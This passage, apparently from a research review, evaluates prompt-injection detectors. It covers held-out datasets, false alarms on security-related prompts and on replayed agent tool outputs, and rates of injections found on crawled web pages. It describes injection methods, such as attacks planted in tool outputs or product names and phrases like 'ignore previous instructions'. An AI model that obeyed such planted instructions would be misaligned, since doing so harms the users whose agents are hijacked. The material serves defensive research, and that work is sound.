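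On five mixed datasets, Fomin found that accuracy fell by an average of 12.5 points, so datasets with a single label do not fully explain the gap. The pooled AUROC of 0.912 should be interpreted carefully because it ranks together the scores of 17 different classifiers, and 0.6 from one may not mean the same as 0.6 from another. Part of the fall may come from a dataset's scores moving up or down together, as in the earlier example of a new document format, rather than from worse ranking within each dataset. The thresholds that gave the best F1 on individual datasets ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, which fits this explanation. Even if it is correct, an operator would still have to pick one threshold before seeing the new source.

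InjecAgent, a dataset of injections planted in tool responses, is the closest match to the inputs of an agent's detector. The Llama probe flagged 98.9% of it without having trained on it, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B, the smallest of the four models, flagged none. The Llama probe may recognise planted instructions, or it may only score the unfamiliar tool format as an attack. Distinguishing the two would require benign tool responses in the same format, but every InjecAgent sample is an attack, and the five benign datasets contain only emails and user prompts.

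### Shortcuts and attempts to remove them

Fomin also trained a classifier to name the dataset each sample came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, against a baseline of 5.6%, when it used the output of a sparse autoencoder, and 89.1% of the time when it used the raw activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any one text. Ideally each feature stands for one recognisable concept, such as role-play or an encoded payload, so a researcher can inspect what a probe relies on.

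To find features that depend on a particular dataset, Fomin compared the weight of each feature in the full attack classifier with its weight after each dataset had been removed. If w is the full weight of feature j and w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight without dataset i, its retention is

r = the smallest value of w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ ÷ w over all datasets i

A retention near 1 means that the feature matters about equally whichever dataset is missing. One feature kept only 3% of its weight when the jayavibhav dataset was removed. Fomin counted any feature with a retention below 0.5 as a shortcut, and found 14 among the 50 features with the largest weights for Llama and 22 among the 50 for Google's Gemma. The share for Llama is rough, since it ranges from 14% to 56% as the cut-off moves between 0.3 and 0.7. Low retention also doesn't prove that a feature is an artefact. A feature that responds to injections in tool output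 could be legitimate and still lose its weight if the only dataset with such injections were removed.

Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Deleting all 14 shortcut features from the Llama probe changed its AUROC by only 0.1 points, because the probe could rely on other features. Some of the gap probably comes from attacks that differ in substance from those in the training data. Two of the datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, consist of direct requests for harmful content. Accuracy on the pair was 71.1% when they were held out one at a time but 44.6% when both were held out together, which suggests that the probe needs similar examples in its training data.

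Seven standard remedies had little effect on average accuracy over left-out datasets, which was 81.8% for the Llama probe. The changes ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. Giving small datasets more weight made results slightly worse. Adversarial training, which penalises a classifier for keeping information that identifies the dataset, raised accuracy by 0.4 points but was unstable from run to run.

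The most informative failure came from removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Recall rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of injections in emails, but fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Fomin takes this as a sign that the information that identifies datasets partly overlaps with the information that identifies attacks, so removing the dataset information would also damage attack detection. Fomin tuned the seven remedies only moderately, so their failure does not rule out a better one.

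### Benign text that resembles an attack

Most of the benign text in these datasets looks nothing like an injection. Tests for over-flagging go back to NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts that Li and colleagues seeded with words typical of injections, such as "ignore" and "system". They used it to show that detectors often react to these words rather than to intent. They developed PIGuard to reduce the problem, but it still gave its top score to the password confirmation mentioned earlier.

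Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, show that trigger words can help a detector on one test and hurt it on another. They trained detectors on three public datasets and tested them on others held out whole. One detector initially used only word frequencies. Adding handwritten flags for phrases that tell a model to ignore its rules, mention its system prompt or give it a new role raised the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.92 on new samples from the training datasets. On a held-out mix of injections and NotInject prompts, the flags lowered the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.78 and recall at 1% FPR from 23.2% to 1.1%.

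NotInject depends on planted words, so it may understate over-flagging on ordinary writing. *PIDS-Bench* adds 872 benign prompts from three public collections of chats and instructions, selected because they concern security, system prompts or model behaviour, without using any detector's scores. The benchmark's creators also wrote 600 prompts, called curated, to be as easy as possible to mistake for attacks. A second annotator labelled a sample of 200 prompts from both groups without seeing the first annotator's labels, and the two agreed on whether the prompt was benign in 199 cases, so labelling errors cannot explain high FPRs.

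The benchmark covers seven detectors. Its creators trained the first three in the table below. The other four are two injection detectors and two broader safety classifiers, used as published.

| Detector | F1 on ordinary test split | FPR, public sources | FPR, curated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% |
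| ProtectAI v2 | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% |

DeBERTa-v3 has the best F1 and wrongly flags only 1.2% of the benign text in the ordinary test split, but it flags nearly a third of the security-related prompts from public sources. *PIDS-Bench* suggests that training specifically on injections causes over-flagging. The table only partly supports this, because ProtectAI v2 is also an injection detector and has the lowest FPR on the public prompts.

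No threshold gave any of the three trained detectors both an F1 of at least 0.95 and an FPR of at most 10% on the public prompts. This held in all five training runs of each detector, which differed only in their random seed. For DeBERTa-v3, the lowest FPR that kept F1 at 0.95 or above averaged 22.6%. *PIDS-Bench* gives the distribution of scores for only one run, in which 32.1% of the security-related prompts scored 0.9 or more and 62.8% scored 0.1 or less, so the false alarms were not borderline cases.

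The same clustering makes the threshold nearly arbitrary. The value that maximised F1 on validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across the five DeBERTa-v3 runs, with almost no difference in F1. The choice hardly affects results on these test sets, but it could matter a great deal for a new kind of document whose scores fall in between.

Domain and format also had effects that the ordinary test split did not reveal, such as the fall in DistilBERT's recall on programming text mentioned earlier. On legal text, the word-frequency detector kept a recall of 0.968 but had an FPR of 0.252, against zero on medical text. The error rate was even higher when only the format of security-related prompts changed. DeBERTa-v3 flagged 71.9% of them when they were wrapped in JSON, a data format that many tools return, compared with 38.3% of the full security-related set in its original form. However, the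 wrapped prompts already contained suspicious vocabulary, so this result is weak evidence of how often the detector would flag ordinary JSON, such as a weather report.

### Why extra benign examples helped only on similar ones

To reduce over-flagging, the benchmark's creators retrained the two neural detectors with 419 added benign examples that resemble attacks, curated in much the same way as the 600 test prompts. DeBERTa-v3's FPR fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the curated test prompts. On the public prompts it went from 31.4% to 31.0%, which is within the variation between runs. DistilBERT's FPR fell from 48.4% to 1.2% on curated prompts and from 46.1% to 39.0% on public ones, but the second change was too small to be statistically significant over five runs.

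The detectors most likely learned to recognise the style of the added examples. That is enough to pass a test written in the same style, but it doesn't teach a detector to tell a prompt that discusses an instruction from one that gives it. Adding more of these examples didn't help, since the FPR on public prompts showed no trend as the number of added examples grew from 100 to 419. Nobody has tested whether extra examples drawn from the public sources would work better, so the result is evidence against this set of examples, not against the method in general.

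The form of the prompts accounts for part of the remaining problem. Among prompts from public sources, DeBERTa-v3 flagged 59.1% of those with explicit commands such as "act as a …" and 24.7% of the rest. The source mattered too, with an FPR of 37.0% on prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real chatbot conversations, and 4.7% on prompts from Dolly, a set of instructions. The training data included paraphrased benign examples from Dolly but none from LMSYS. That may explain the lower FPR on Dolly, but the two collections also differ in content. Leaving each source out of training in turn, then restoring it, would separate the two explanations, and *PIDS-Bench* lists that experiment as future work.

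### Recall when false alarms must be rare

The FPRs in these experiments are far above what a busy system could tolerate. Jacob and colleagues doubt that any model provider would deploy a detector that wrongly blocks 3% of harmless use, so their PromptShield benchmark measures recall at FPRs between 1% and 0.05%. It also uses different datasets for training and evaluation. For example, the detector is trained on chats from Ultrachat and evaluated on chats from LMSYS.

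Meta reported 71% recall at 1% FPR for its detector PromptGuard, but on the PromptShield evaluation data the detector's recall at about the same FPR was 12.8%. PromptGuard's AUROC on that data was 0.874, the highest of the existing detectors. InjecGuard, later renamed PIGuard, had an AUROC of only 0.765 but caught more attacks at 1% FPR (20.4%). Choosing between the two by AUROC would therefore select the worse detector for a system that must keep false alarms rare.

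Jacob and colleagues' own detector, built on Llama-3.1-8B, had an AUROC of 0.998. Its recall was 94.8% at 1% FPR, 65.3% at 0.1% (the figure given earlier) and 47.5% at 0.05%. These figures are probably optimistic. The team set the thresholds on the evaluation data, and they write that in retrospect they should have used separate validation data. Their training and evaluation attacks also share four templates, although the wording that links the injected task to the original one differs, so the attacks are less new to the detector than the benign text is. With about 24,000 evaluation samples in total, an FPR of 0.1% means at most 24 false alarms.

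Akinrele and Gowda also found that a detector with a better overall score can have lower recall at a low FPR. On a held-out mix of harmful requests and ordinary instructions, two neural detectors, DeBERTa and RoBERTa, had macro-F1 scores (the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for benign text) of 0.753 and 0.748. At 1% FPR, however, DeBERTa caught 33.7% of the attacks and RoBERTa caught 43.6%. A third detector, which combined several models, had an AUROC of 0.78 but caught no attacks at that FPR.

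The researchers also tested the injection scanner of LLM Guard, an open security toolkit, which runs the ProtectAI v2 classifier. On the mix with NotInject prompts, it caught no attacks at 1% FPR and 0.3% of them at 5%. On Qualifire, whose benign prompts do not deliberately imitate attacks, it had the highest recall of the compared detectors at both rates. Akinrele and Gowda conclude that a detector's rank depends on the kind of test, but individual rankings from such a small study are fragile. They trained their own detectors on just 694 examples, and the NotInject mix has 339 benign prompts, so 1% FPR allows three false alarms. DeBERTa's recall at 5% FPR on that mix averaged 60% over three random splits of the training data, with a standard deviation of 37 points.

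### From held-out datasets to live traffic

Holding out a dataset isolates the effect of a new source. The training method stays the same and the labels are known, so the experimenter can see whether recall or the false positive rate has changed. But the held-out dataset may not resemble an operator's traffic. Fomin notes that the test understates the gap between benchmark and deployment performance if the datasets were constructed in similar ways, and can understate or overstate it if they are unrepresentative. The test also measures a fixed shift in the data, so a good result doesn't show that the classifier will withstand attackers who adapt.

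Benign stress sets are further from live traffic, because their creators select text for its difficulty. *PIDS-Bench* warns that its FPRs describe a detector's sensitivity to such text and do not forecast the rate in any deployment. To forecast that rate, the operator would also need to know what share of benign inputs is security-related. Suppose DeBERTa-v3's FPR of 31.4% applied to all security-related text and its 1.2% to everything else. If the share were 1%, the mixture rule would give an overall FPR of 1.5%. At a security company where the share was 30%, the overall FPR would be 10.3%.

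Even that calculation assumes that one rate fits every type of text. When each of Fomin's five benign datasets was left out in turn, the Llama probe's FPR was 0.4% on Dolly, 2.0% on a second set of instructions, 4.9% and 7.6% on two collections of prompts, and 17.4% on Enron emails. The average, weighted by size, is 6.8%, which fits none of the five well. An operator whose agent reads mostly email has some reason to plan for the Enron figure. None of the five datasets is comparable to database records or calendar entries, so the true rate for those could lie outside this range.

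## Experiments on replayed tool outputs

An agent's detector mostly screens records, lists and one-line confirmations, but leave-one-dataset-out tests have included almost no benign examples of these. Liu's October 2026 study adds some by running fifteen released detectors on tool outputs from two simulated agent environments. It compares the results with the detectors' scores on an older injection benchmark.

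### Replaying tool calls without a model

*AgentDojo* provides the tool calls that complete each of its 97 user tasks. To pay a bill, for example, the calls read the bill file and then send the money. Liu's program executes these calls in the environment's default state, without any language model, and records the 339 outputs exactly as an agent would receive them. The default state contains no planted attacks, so every output is benign and any flag is a false alarm, without an annotator having to decide what counts as an injection.

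Replay also gives every detector the same inputs. A live agent varies its calls from run to run and may react to a blocked output by trying something else, which would mix the agent's errors with the detector's. However, the replayed calls are all correct, whereas a live agent also makes wrong calls and gets error messages back.

The second environment, τ-bench, simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. It has different authors and tools from *AgentDojo*, and its outputs are in JSON instead of YAML, which are both formats for data with named fields. Replaying the solutions to 675 tasks gives 1,533 benign outputs.

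Liu puts an attack text into every place in *AgentDojo* that an outsider could write to, replays the same calls, and labels an output as containing an attack if it differs from its clean version. Simply searching each output for the attack text had failed because *AgentDojo* re-wraps long lines when it writes YAML. The search missed every copy of one multi-line attack and labelled those outputs benign, so a detector that caught them would have appeared to raise false alarms.

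τ-bench has no places for attacks, so Liu added one in the product names, which a seller on a marketplace would write. The attacks there are 62 instructions from InjecAgent. The older benchmark is BIPIA, by Yi, Xie and colleagues (2023), which inserts attacks into emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

The table gives each detector's FPR at its default threshold of 0.5, and its recall at a threshold that Liu set separately on each benchmark to give a 1% FPR. "Ordinary text" means 7,504 passages from software READMEs, business emails and educational web pages. The last two rows show judges, which are general-purpose models that read the user's request along with the tool output. They answer yes or no to whether the output pushes the assistant towards anything beyond that request.

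| Detector | FPR, ordinary text | FPR, *AgentDojo* | FPR, τ-bench | Recall, *AgentDojo* | Recall, τ-bench | Recall, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 99.9% | 78.5% | 93.1% | 23.4% | 18.7% | 4.9% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.3% | 3.5% | 5.1% | 0.7% | 23.3% | 0.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| ProtectAI v2-small | 1.6% | 12.1% | 1.4% | 7.6% | 30.1% | 1.4% |
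| TestSavant-L | 3.8% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 27.8% | 24.5% | 16.3% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 5.8% | 31.9% | 4.8% | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 18.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 61.1% | 21.9% | 4.6% |
| Sentinel v2 | 17.2% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 68.7% | 20.2% |
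| Sheltron | 12.0% | 10.6% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | – | – | 4.4% | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Judge (Llama-3.1-8B) | – | – | 5.4% | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

### False alarms on tool outputs

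False positive rates on tool outputs range from 0% to 93.1%, and a detector's rate on prose does not predict its rate on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flags 0.5% of the web passages and 1.2% of the emails, but 30.1% of *AgentDojo* outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench outputs. Qualifire Sentinel flags 18.2% of ordinary text but less than 1% of each set of tool outputs. The flagged outputs contain no instructions that could explain the alarms.

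The ranking of detectors by FPR is fairly stable between the two agent environments. Liu measures this with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of detector pairs that have the same order on both benchmarks minus the share that have opposite orders. The correlation is 0.67 (p = 0.001), so about five in six pairs have the same order on both.

The rates themselves are much less stable. Prompt Guard 1's rate falls from 31.9% on *AgentDojo* to 4.8% on τ-bench, while Prismor's rises from 6.5% to 46.2%. An operator who used Prismor's 6.5% to predict its rate on a new set of tools could be wrong by a factor of seven. Five detectors come closest to having a rate that carries over, staying at or below 1% in both environments, but two simulated environments are a small sample of the tools an agent might use.

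### From flagged outputs to stopped tasks

A user notices a stopped task, not a flagged output. If a task needs n outputs and the detector errs independently on each with probability F, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − F)ⁿ

*AgentDojo* has 339 outputs over 97 tasks, so n is about 3.5. For ProtectAI v2, F is 30.1%, so if errors were independent, 71% of tasks would have at least one flag. Liu found at least one in 69.1% of tasks. Differences in task length alone would bring the expected figure slightly below 71%, so this detector's errors look almost independent.

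PIGuard's errors tend to fall in the same tasks. Its FPR of 29.5% would stop about 70% of tasks if errors were independent, but it stopped 59.8%. ProtectAI v2 raised 102 false alarms across 67 tasks, while PIGuard raised 100 across only 58. Prompt Guard 1 raised the most, 108, yet stopped only 52 tasks. Its errors also cluster, perhaps because a task often calls similar tools several times and the detector misjudges their format each time. Ranking these three detectors by FPR would therefore give the wrong order for a system that stops at the first flag.

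The formula also shows that, if errors are independent, such a system with an FPR of 1% per output stops 3.5% of tasks that need 3.5 outputs and 6.8% of tasks that need seven. Keeping stopped tasks to 1% would require an FPR of about 0.3% even for the shorter tasks.

Liu counts a task as blocked after any false alarm, whether the system halts or only drops the flagged output. This is right for a system that halts but probably too pessimistic for one that continues. If a detector removes the message "Password updated", the password has still changed, and the agent may well carry on. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated results for 76 of *AgentDojo*'s tasks from its published logs of live agents. Without attacks or defences, an agent using GPT-4o completed 51 of them (67.1%). With the injection classifier that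 comes with *AgentDojo*, it completed 32 (42.1%), a drop of more than a third that replay alone cannot measure.

### Recall from one benchmark to another

Recall transfers worse than the FPR. At a 1% FPR, PIGuard catches 95.1% of BIPIA attacks, the highest recall of the fifteen detectors, but only 2.1% of *AgentDojo* attacks, which ranks it thirteenth. Prismor falls from 72.2% on *AgentDojo* to 15.2% on τ-bench, while Sheltron rises from 20.1% to 95.2%. The rank correlation for recall is 0.01 between BIPIA and *AgentDojo*, 0.28 between *AgentDojo* and τ-bench, and 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench. None of these correlations is statistically significant, but a test on only fifteen detectors could easily miss a moderate true correlation.

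Changing only the attack's wording has less effect on recall. When Liu replaced three of *AgentDojo*'s attack templates with five others in the same tool outputs, Horizon-Labs's recall rose from 82.2% to 87.9% and PIGuard's from 2.1% to 7.9%. Two of the five were variants of an earlier template, so this was a mild test. None of the attacks adapts to the detector, so these recalls are upper bounds.

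At its default threshold, PIGuard flags 73.1% of the attacks, but it also flags 20.0% of the benign outputs in the same test, many with scores as high as those of the attacks. Its 2.1% reflects this overlap, because a threshold high enough to let the benign outputs through also lets nearly all the attacks through. Other detectors flag far fewer attacks on one benchmark than on another. At its default threshold, ProtectAI v2 catches 58.6% of attacks on *AgentDojo* but 9.0% on BIPIA, where its AUROC is 0.32, worse than chance. The Llama judge's detection rate falls from 87.0% to 15.9%.

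Even PIGuard's recall of 73.1% overstates how well it detects attacks. Of *AgentDojo*'s 339 outputs, 144 include text that an attacker could change and 195 do not. PIGuard flags 100 of the 339 when all are clean, and Liu's results for the attack test imply that 39 of these are among the 195. The other 61 must be among the 144, so PIGuard flags 42% of those outputs before any attack is planted. Planting an attack raises the figure to 73.1%. For ProtectAI v2, it rises only from 44% to 58.6%. Much of the recall measured at the default threshold is thus a reaction to the text around the attack. The attack test does not show this because its benign examples are the 195 outputs that an attacker cannot change, many of which are presumably short confirmations.

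The 1% FPR on *AgentDojo* also rests on very few cases. The test has 585 benign outputs, but these are in effect the same 195 counted three times, once for each attack template. A 1% FPR allows five flags, and each distinct false alarm adds three, so only one distinct benign output can be flagged. For example, the Llama judge's recall of 55.3% has a wide 95% interval, from 26.6% to 75.2%, which Liu attributes to a few benign outputs with high scores. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the copies as separate outputs.

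Liu picked each threshold on the test's own benign outputs, which guarantees an FPR of 1% or less. A threshold chosen in advance can produce a much higher FPR, as PIGuard's results show. PIGuard's FPR on BIPIA is only 0.2% at the default threshold, so an operator who used BIPIA to set a 1% FPR would choose a threshold no higher than the default. That threshold would flag at least 29.5% of clean *AgentDojo* outputs.

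### What the detectors had trained on

PIGuard's lead on BIPIA had already influenced advice to practitioners. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, Mozilla.ai's comparison of open detectors, reported that PIGuard had a recall of 0.96 on BIPIA's emails and 0.94 on its tables, and called it a strong guardrail that was also permissive enough to let benign prompts through. However, the benign examples were 11,248 prompts from another dataset, WildGuardMix, rather than emails or tables, so a detector could do well partly by telling the two sources apart. PIGuard's published precision was 0.79 with the emails and 0.88 with the tables, which implies that it flagged about a quarter of the benign prompts in both tests. Precision was higher with the tables only because there were twice as many of them as emails. Recall also varied widely within BIPIA for another detector, Sentinel,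 which caught 82% of the attacks in emails and 2% of those in tables.

PIGuard's developers published its training data, and Liu searched it for the opening characters of BIPIA's attacks and clean documents. The data contains 1,116 BIPIA inputs, which are complete emails, tables and code answers with and without attacks. These include 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half and 31% of its clean emails. None of the attacks in the test half appears, and the 95.1% covers only those attacks. Including the training half would raise it only to 97.9%. PIGuard had therefore not memorised the test attacks, but it had trained on the same kinds of document with attacks inserted in the same way, so the test is effectively a random split. The search finds only verbatim copies, so the true overlap may be larger.

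PIGuard's training data includes 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but as short prompts with a median length of 178 characters, not inside tool outputs. When Liu planted all 62 in τ-bench's product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those with one of the other nine. PIGuard showed no benefit from having seen an attack when the text around it was new. With only nine unseen attacks, the comparison could miss a modest benefit, but a large one is unlikely.

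Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training inputs. Horizon-Labs is the main evidence for this. Its developers published the script that assembles its training data, which includes five datasets of injections in documents and tool responses. A search of those five found no attack from any of the three benchmarks, yet Horizon-Labs has the highest recall in both agent environments. Prismor also fits the explanation. The model card for its prompt-guard-1.5b describes a small language model fine-tuned on about 10,000 labelled examples to judge an input prompt. Prismor catches most of AgentDojo's attacks, which address the model directly, as a hostile prompt would, but it misses most of the InjecAgent instructions inside product names.

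Other detectors fit this pattern less well. The two Prompt Guard 2 models have near-zero FPRs on tool outputs and catch more than half the attacks in both environments, though their documentation mentions no training on agent data. Sheltron was trained on agent data, and its model card presents it as suitable for use inside agents, but it flags 10.6% of clean *AgentDojo* outputs and catches only a fifth of the attacks at a 1% FPR. The detectors also differ in size, architecture and how much text they can read. PIGuard and ProtectAI v2 cut each input off after 512 tokens (word fragments), so they cannot detect attacks that appear only after that point, while Horizon-Labs reads up to 2,048. Liu did not train one model on the same attacks in different forms, which would have isolated the effect of form. Only two of the fifteen detectors have training data public enough to audit.

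Detection rates also depend on the attacker's goal. All of *AgentDojo*'s attacks try to make the model take an action, such as sending money. Some of BIPIA's attacks ask the model to do an unrelated but harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, and no other detector or judge caught more than 39%. Other BIPIA attacks try to change how the model answers the user's own request. Sheltron caught 87% of those and the Qwen judge 1%, as might be expected, since Liu's prompt told the judge to look for actions or tasks that the user did not ask for.

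### Markup, field names and declared sources

Some false alarms come from a document's formatting. PIGuard flagged 24.6% of the README passages, mostly ones full of HTML tables, badges and links. When Liu stripped out the markup, the rate fell to 5.6%, and ProtectAI v2's fell from 9.8% to 4.2%. Removing the field names from *AgentDojo*'s YAML and leaving only the values cut PIGuard's FPR from 20.0% to 6.7% in the attack test and barely changed its recall (73.1% before, 74.3% after). *PIDS-Bench* also reports that wrapping benign prompts in JSON raised a detector's FPR, but the outputs here had no suspicious vocabulary.

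Sheltron accepts a label for the source of its input. Labeling outputs as tool results instead of "other" cut its FPR from 85.6% to 4.4% on τ-bench and from 28.6% to 10.6% on AgentDojo. An operator who sets this one label incorrectly could therefore get the τ-bench figure wrong by a factor of nearly twenty. Giving Sheltron the user's request as well, a use its documentation does not describe, raised its FPR on τ-bench to 69.7%.

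These changes take little effort and are worth making at the default threshold, but they did not make a weak detector effective when false alarms had to be rare. Without field names, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of *AgentDojo* attacks at a 1% FPR, and ProtectAI v2 caught 13.2%. Sheltron's recall at that rate was lower with the specific source label (20.1%) than with the generic one (30.3%). Removing field names lowers benign scores overall, but the few benign outputs that set a strict threshold can still score as high as before.

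### Live agents and longer documents

No independent replication of these measurements appears to have been published. Liu is the study's only author and used Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, to write the code, run the experiments and draft the paper. The code is public, so checking the results would take little effort. The study covers open models and some that require a licence agreement, but no commercial detection services. Liu warns that real tool outputs are messier than synthetic records and that absolute rates will differ in use, but expects the same detectors to flag tool outputs too often and those built for agents to still do best.

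*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for the first of these. The team tested three of the same detectors with live agents on 60 new tasks. Three of these researchers had also developed PIGuard. The tool outputs keep real formats such as HTML, and every task requires the agent to follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a prompt to log in before paying. The system discards any output that a detector flags. The figures are the shares of tasks completed when there was no attack.

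| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 51.7% | 60.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 60.0% | 58.3% | 56.7% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.0% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

This is the order we would expect from Liu's FPRs. One task is worth 1.7 points, so the small differences between Prompt Guard 2 and no defence are probably due to chance. The losses with the other two detectors are larger than *AgentDojo*'s rates suggest. If errors were independent, an FPR of 30.1% would leave about 8% of seven-step tasks without a flag, and an agent could still finish some of the flagged tasks. Longer tasks explain part of the loss, and the helpful instructions probably explain much of the rest. A detector that treats any instruction in a tool output as an attack will flag the text that these tasks depend on. Liu's replayed outputs rarely test for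 this, so a low FPR on them does not show that a detector can tell a useful instruction from a hostile one.

Correct flags can also prevent an agent from completing the user's task. When Li and colleagues added attacks, Prompt Guard 2 cut the attackers' success against GPT-4o from 37.8% to 27.2%, but the share of user tasks completed fell from 55.5% to 20.8% because the discarded outputs also held information that the agent needed. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that some attacks in *AgentDojo* overwrite content the task requires, such as the details of a bill, so no detector could enable the agent to complete it.

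The strongest contrary evidence on FPRs comes from long documents. *LongPIBench* (2026) tested nine detectors on synthetic papers for review, résumés, emails and code. Prompt Guard 2, which raised almost no false alarms in Liu's study, wrongly flagged from 41% of benign résumés to 95% of benign emails. The older Prompt Guard, which flagged 31.9% of *AgentDojo*'s outputs, wrongly flagged at most 4% of the benign inputs in *LongPIBench*.

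Length could explain some of this. Meta's instructions for both versions say to split a long text into segments, and Liu takes the highest score, so each extra segment adds another chance of a false alarm. At an error rate of 1% per segment, a text of 100 segments would trigger a false alarm 63% of the time. But length should affect both versions. The scoring could also differ. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard 2*, the first version had a separate class for injections, which the second dropped to concentrate on explicit attacks. Liu added the first version's injection and jailbreak probabilities together, and a test that counted only jailbreaks would produce fewer flags. Whatever the cause, an FPR near zero on short records does not guarantee a low FPR for an agent that summarises long emails.

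The other 2026 evidence on recall agrees with Liu's. *PIArena* (2026) tested defences, including PIGuard and Prompt Guard, across many datasets and attacks, and found that they generalise poorly beyond the tests in their original papers. All these experiments use environments or documents that researchers assembled for the purpose, rather than tool outputs recorded from a deployed agent.

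## Measurements on live web pages

Web pages are the only kind of tool output that researchers have sampled at scale outside the laboratory. Scans of public web archives provide estimates of how common injections are, and a collection of pages read by a working browser agent can be used to test detectors on real injections planted by strangers. Together, these sources show how low a detector's FPR on an agent's ordinary browsing would have to be, though neither measures that rate.

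### How often a crawled page contains an injection

Common Crawl is a public archive of billions of web pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion URLs, about half of the archive's October 2025 edition, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They took the phrases from earlier research and added variants with other verbs and nouns. The search produced 27,860 matches. Reviewers then separated instructions aimed at an AI system from tutorials, source code and news articles that only quoted such phrases. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million.

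The keyword search was a simple detector. It flagged 20,350 pages, of which 9,676 had a confirmed injection, so its precision was 48%. Injections were so rare that it could reach this precision only by wrongly flagging very few pages, about 9 per million. Its recall is unknown, since nobody looked for injections on the pages it did not flag.

Nearly half of the confirmed injections (5,408) were in HTTP headers, lines that a server sends ahead of the page. The reviewers accepted every header match as real because such phrases have no ordinary use there. Of the matches outside headers, only 30% were real. An agent that receives only the page itself does not see the headers. Khodayari and colleagues found 5,325 pages with an injection in the body. That count includes results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, as well as crawled pages, so the rate for the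 bodies of crawled pages is at most 4.4 per million.

The injections in the crawl were also concentrated on 285 of its 24.8 million hosts (web server names). In the combined collection from all three sources, one template, an instruction to write a story on some topic, appears on 1,463 pages of two hosts. An agent that regularly visits such a host will meet far more injections than the crawl average of 8 per million pages, and most other agents will meet fewer.

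The wording is just as repetitive. Of the 15,387 injections in the combined collection, 95% follow one of 54 templates, and the most common template is an instruction to return random numbers. A detector that matched the 54 templates would have high recall on this collection. But the search could find only wording close to its list of phrases, so some of the repetition comes from the search method.

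Many operators would not count all of these injections as attacks. Most of the injections try to make a scraper produce garbage, forbid the reuse of personal or copyrighted material, or get a bot to reveal itself. Only 13 injections, on 10 pages, try to extract secrets or a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). For an operator who worries only about that kind of theft, the measured prevalence is at most one page in 120 million.

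### Why an agent may meet a different rate

The rate of 8 per million crawled pages is a lower bound, because a search for known phrases misses injections with new or encoded wording, most injections in other languages, and any injection inside an image. A site can also show its injection only to visitors that look like AI agents and serve a clean page to the crawler.

The pages an agent reads differ from those in a crawl. Users send agents to inboxes, shared documents and social media accounts, which a crawler can't log in to. The rate there could be much higher, because outsiders can write in many of these places. But Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular domains and the highest between ranks 100,000 and one million. If people mostly send agents to well-known sites, the rate on public pages would be below the crawl's average. Job boards and shopping sites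 had raised rates even at high ranks.

The injections tend to stay in place. Among the affected pages with earlier copies in the Internet Archive, 93% already contained an injection three months before the crawl and 66% a year before. An estimate of prevalence should therefore not go out of date within weeks unless attackers' habits change.

Google published some evidence of such a change in April 2026. It searched several Common Crawl editions and found that the number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no counts, and the editions vary between two and three billion pages, so a larger edition could explain part of the rise. Even if the whole rise is real, it multiplies the odds that a flag is correct by only 1.3. Most of the malicious examples were crude and looked like experiments or pranks. *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold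 in the wild*, from the trade publication Help Net Security, describes more ambitious examples that the security company Forcepoint found at about the same time, including one with complete instructions for a PayPal payment.

### Text about injections

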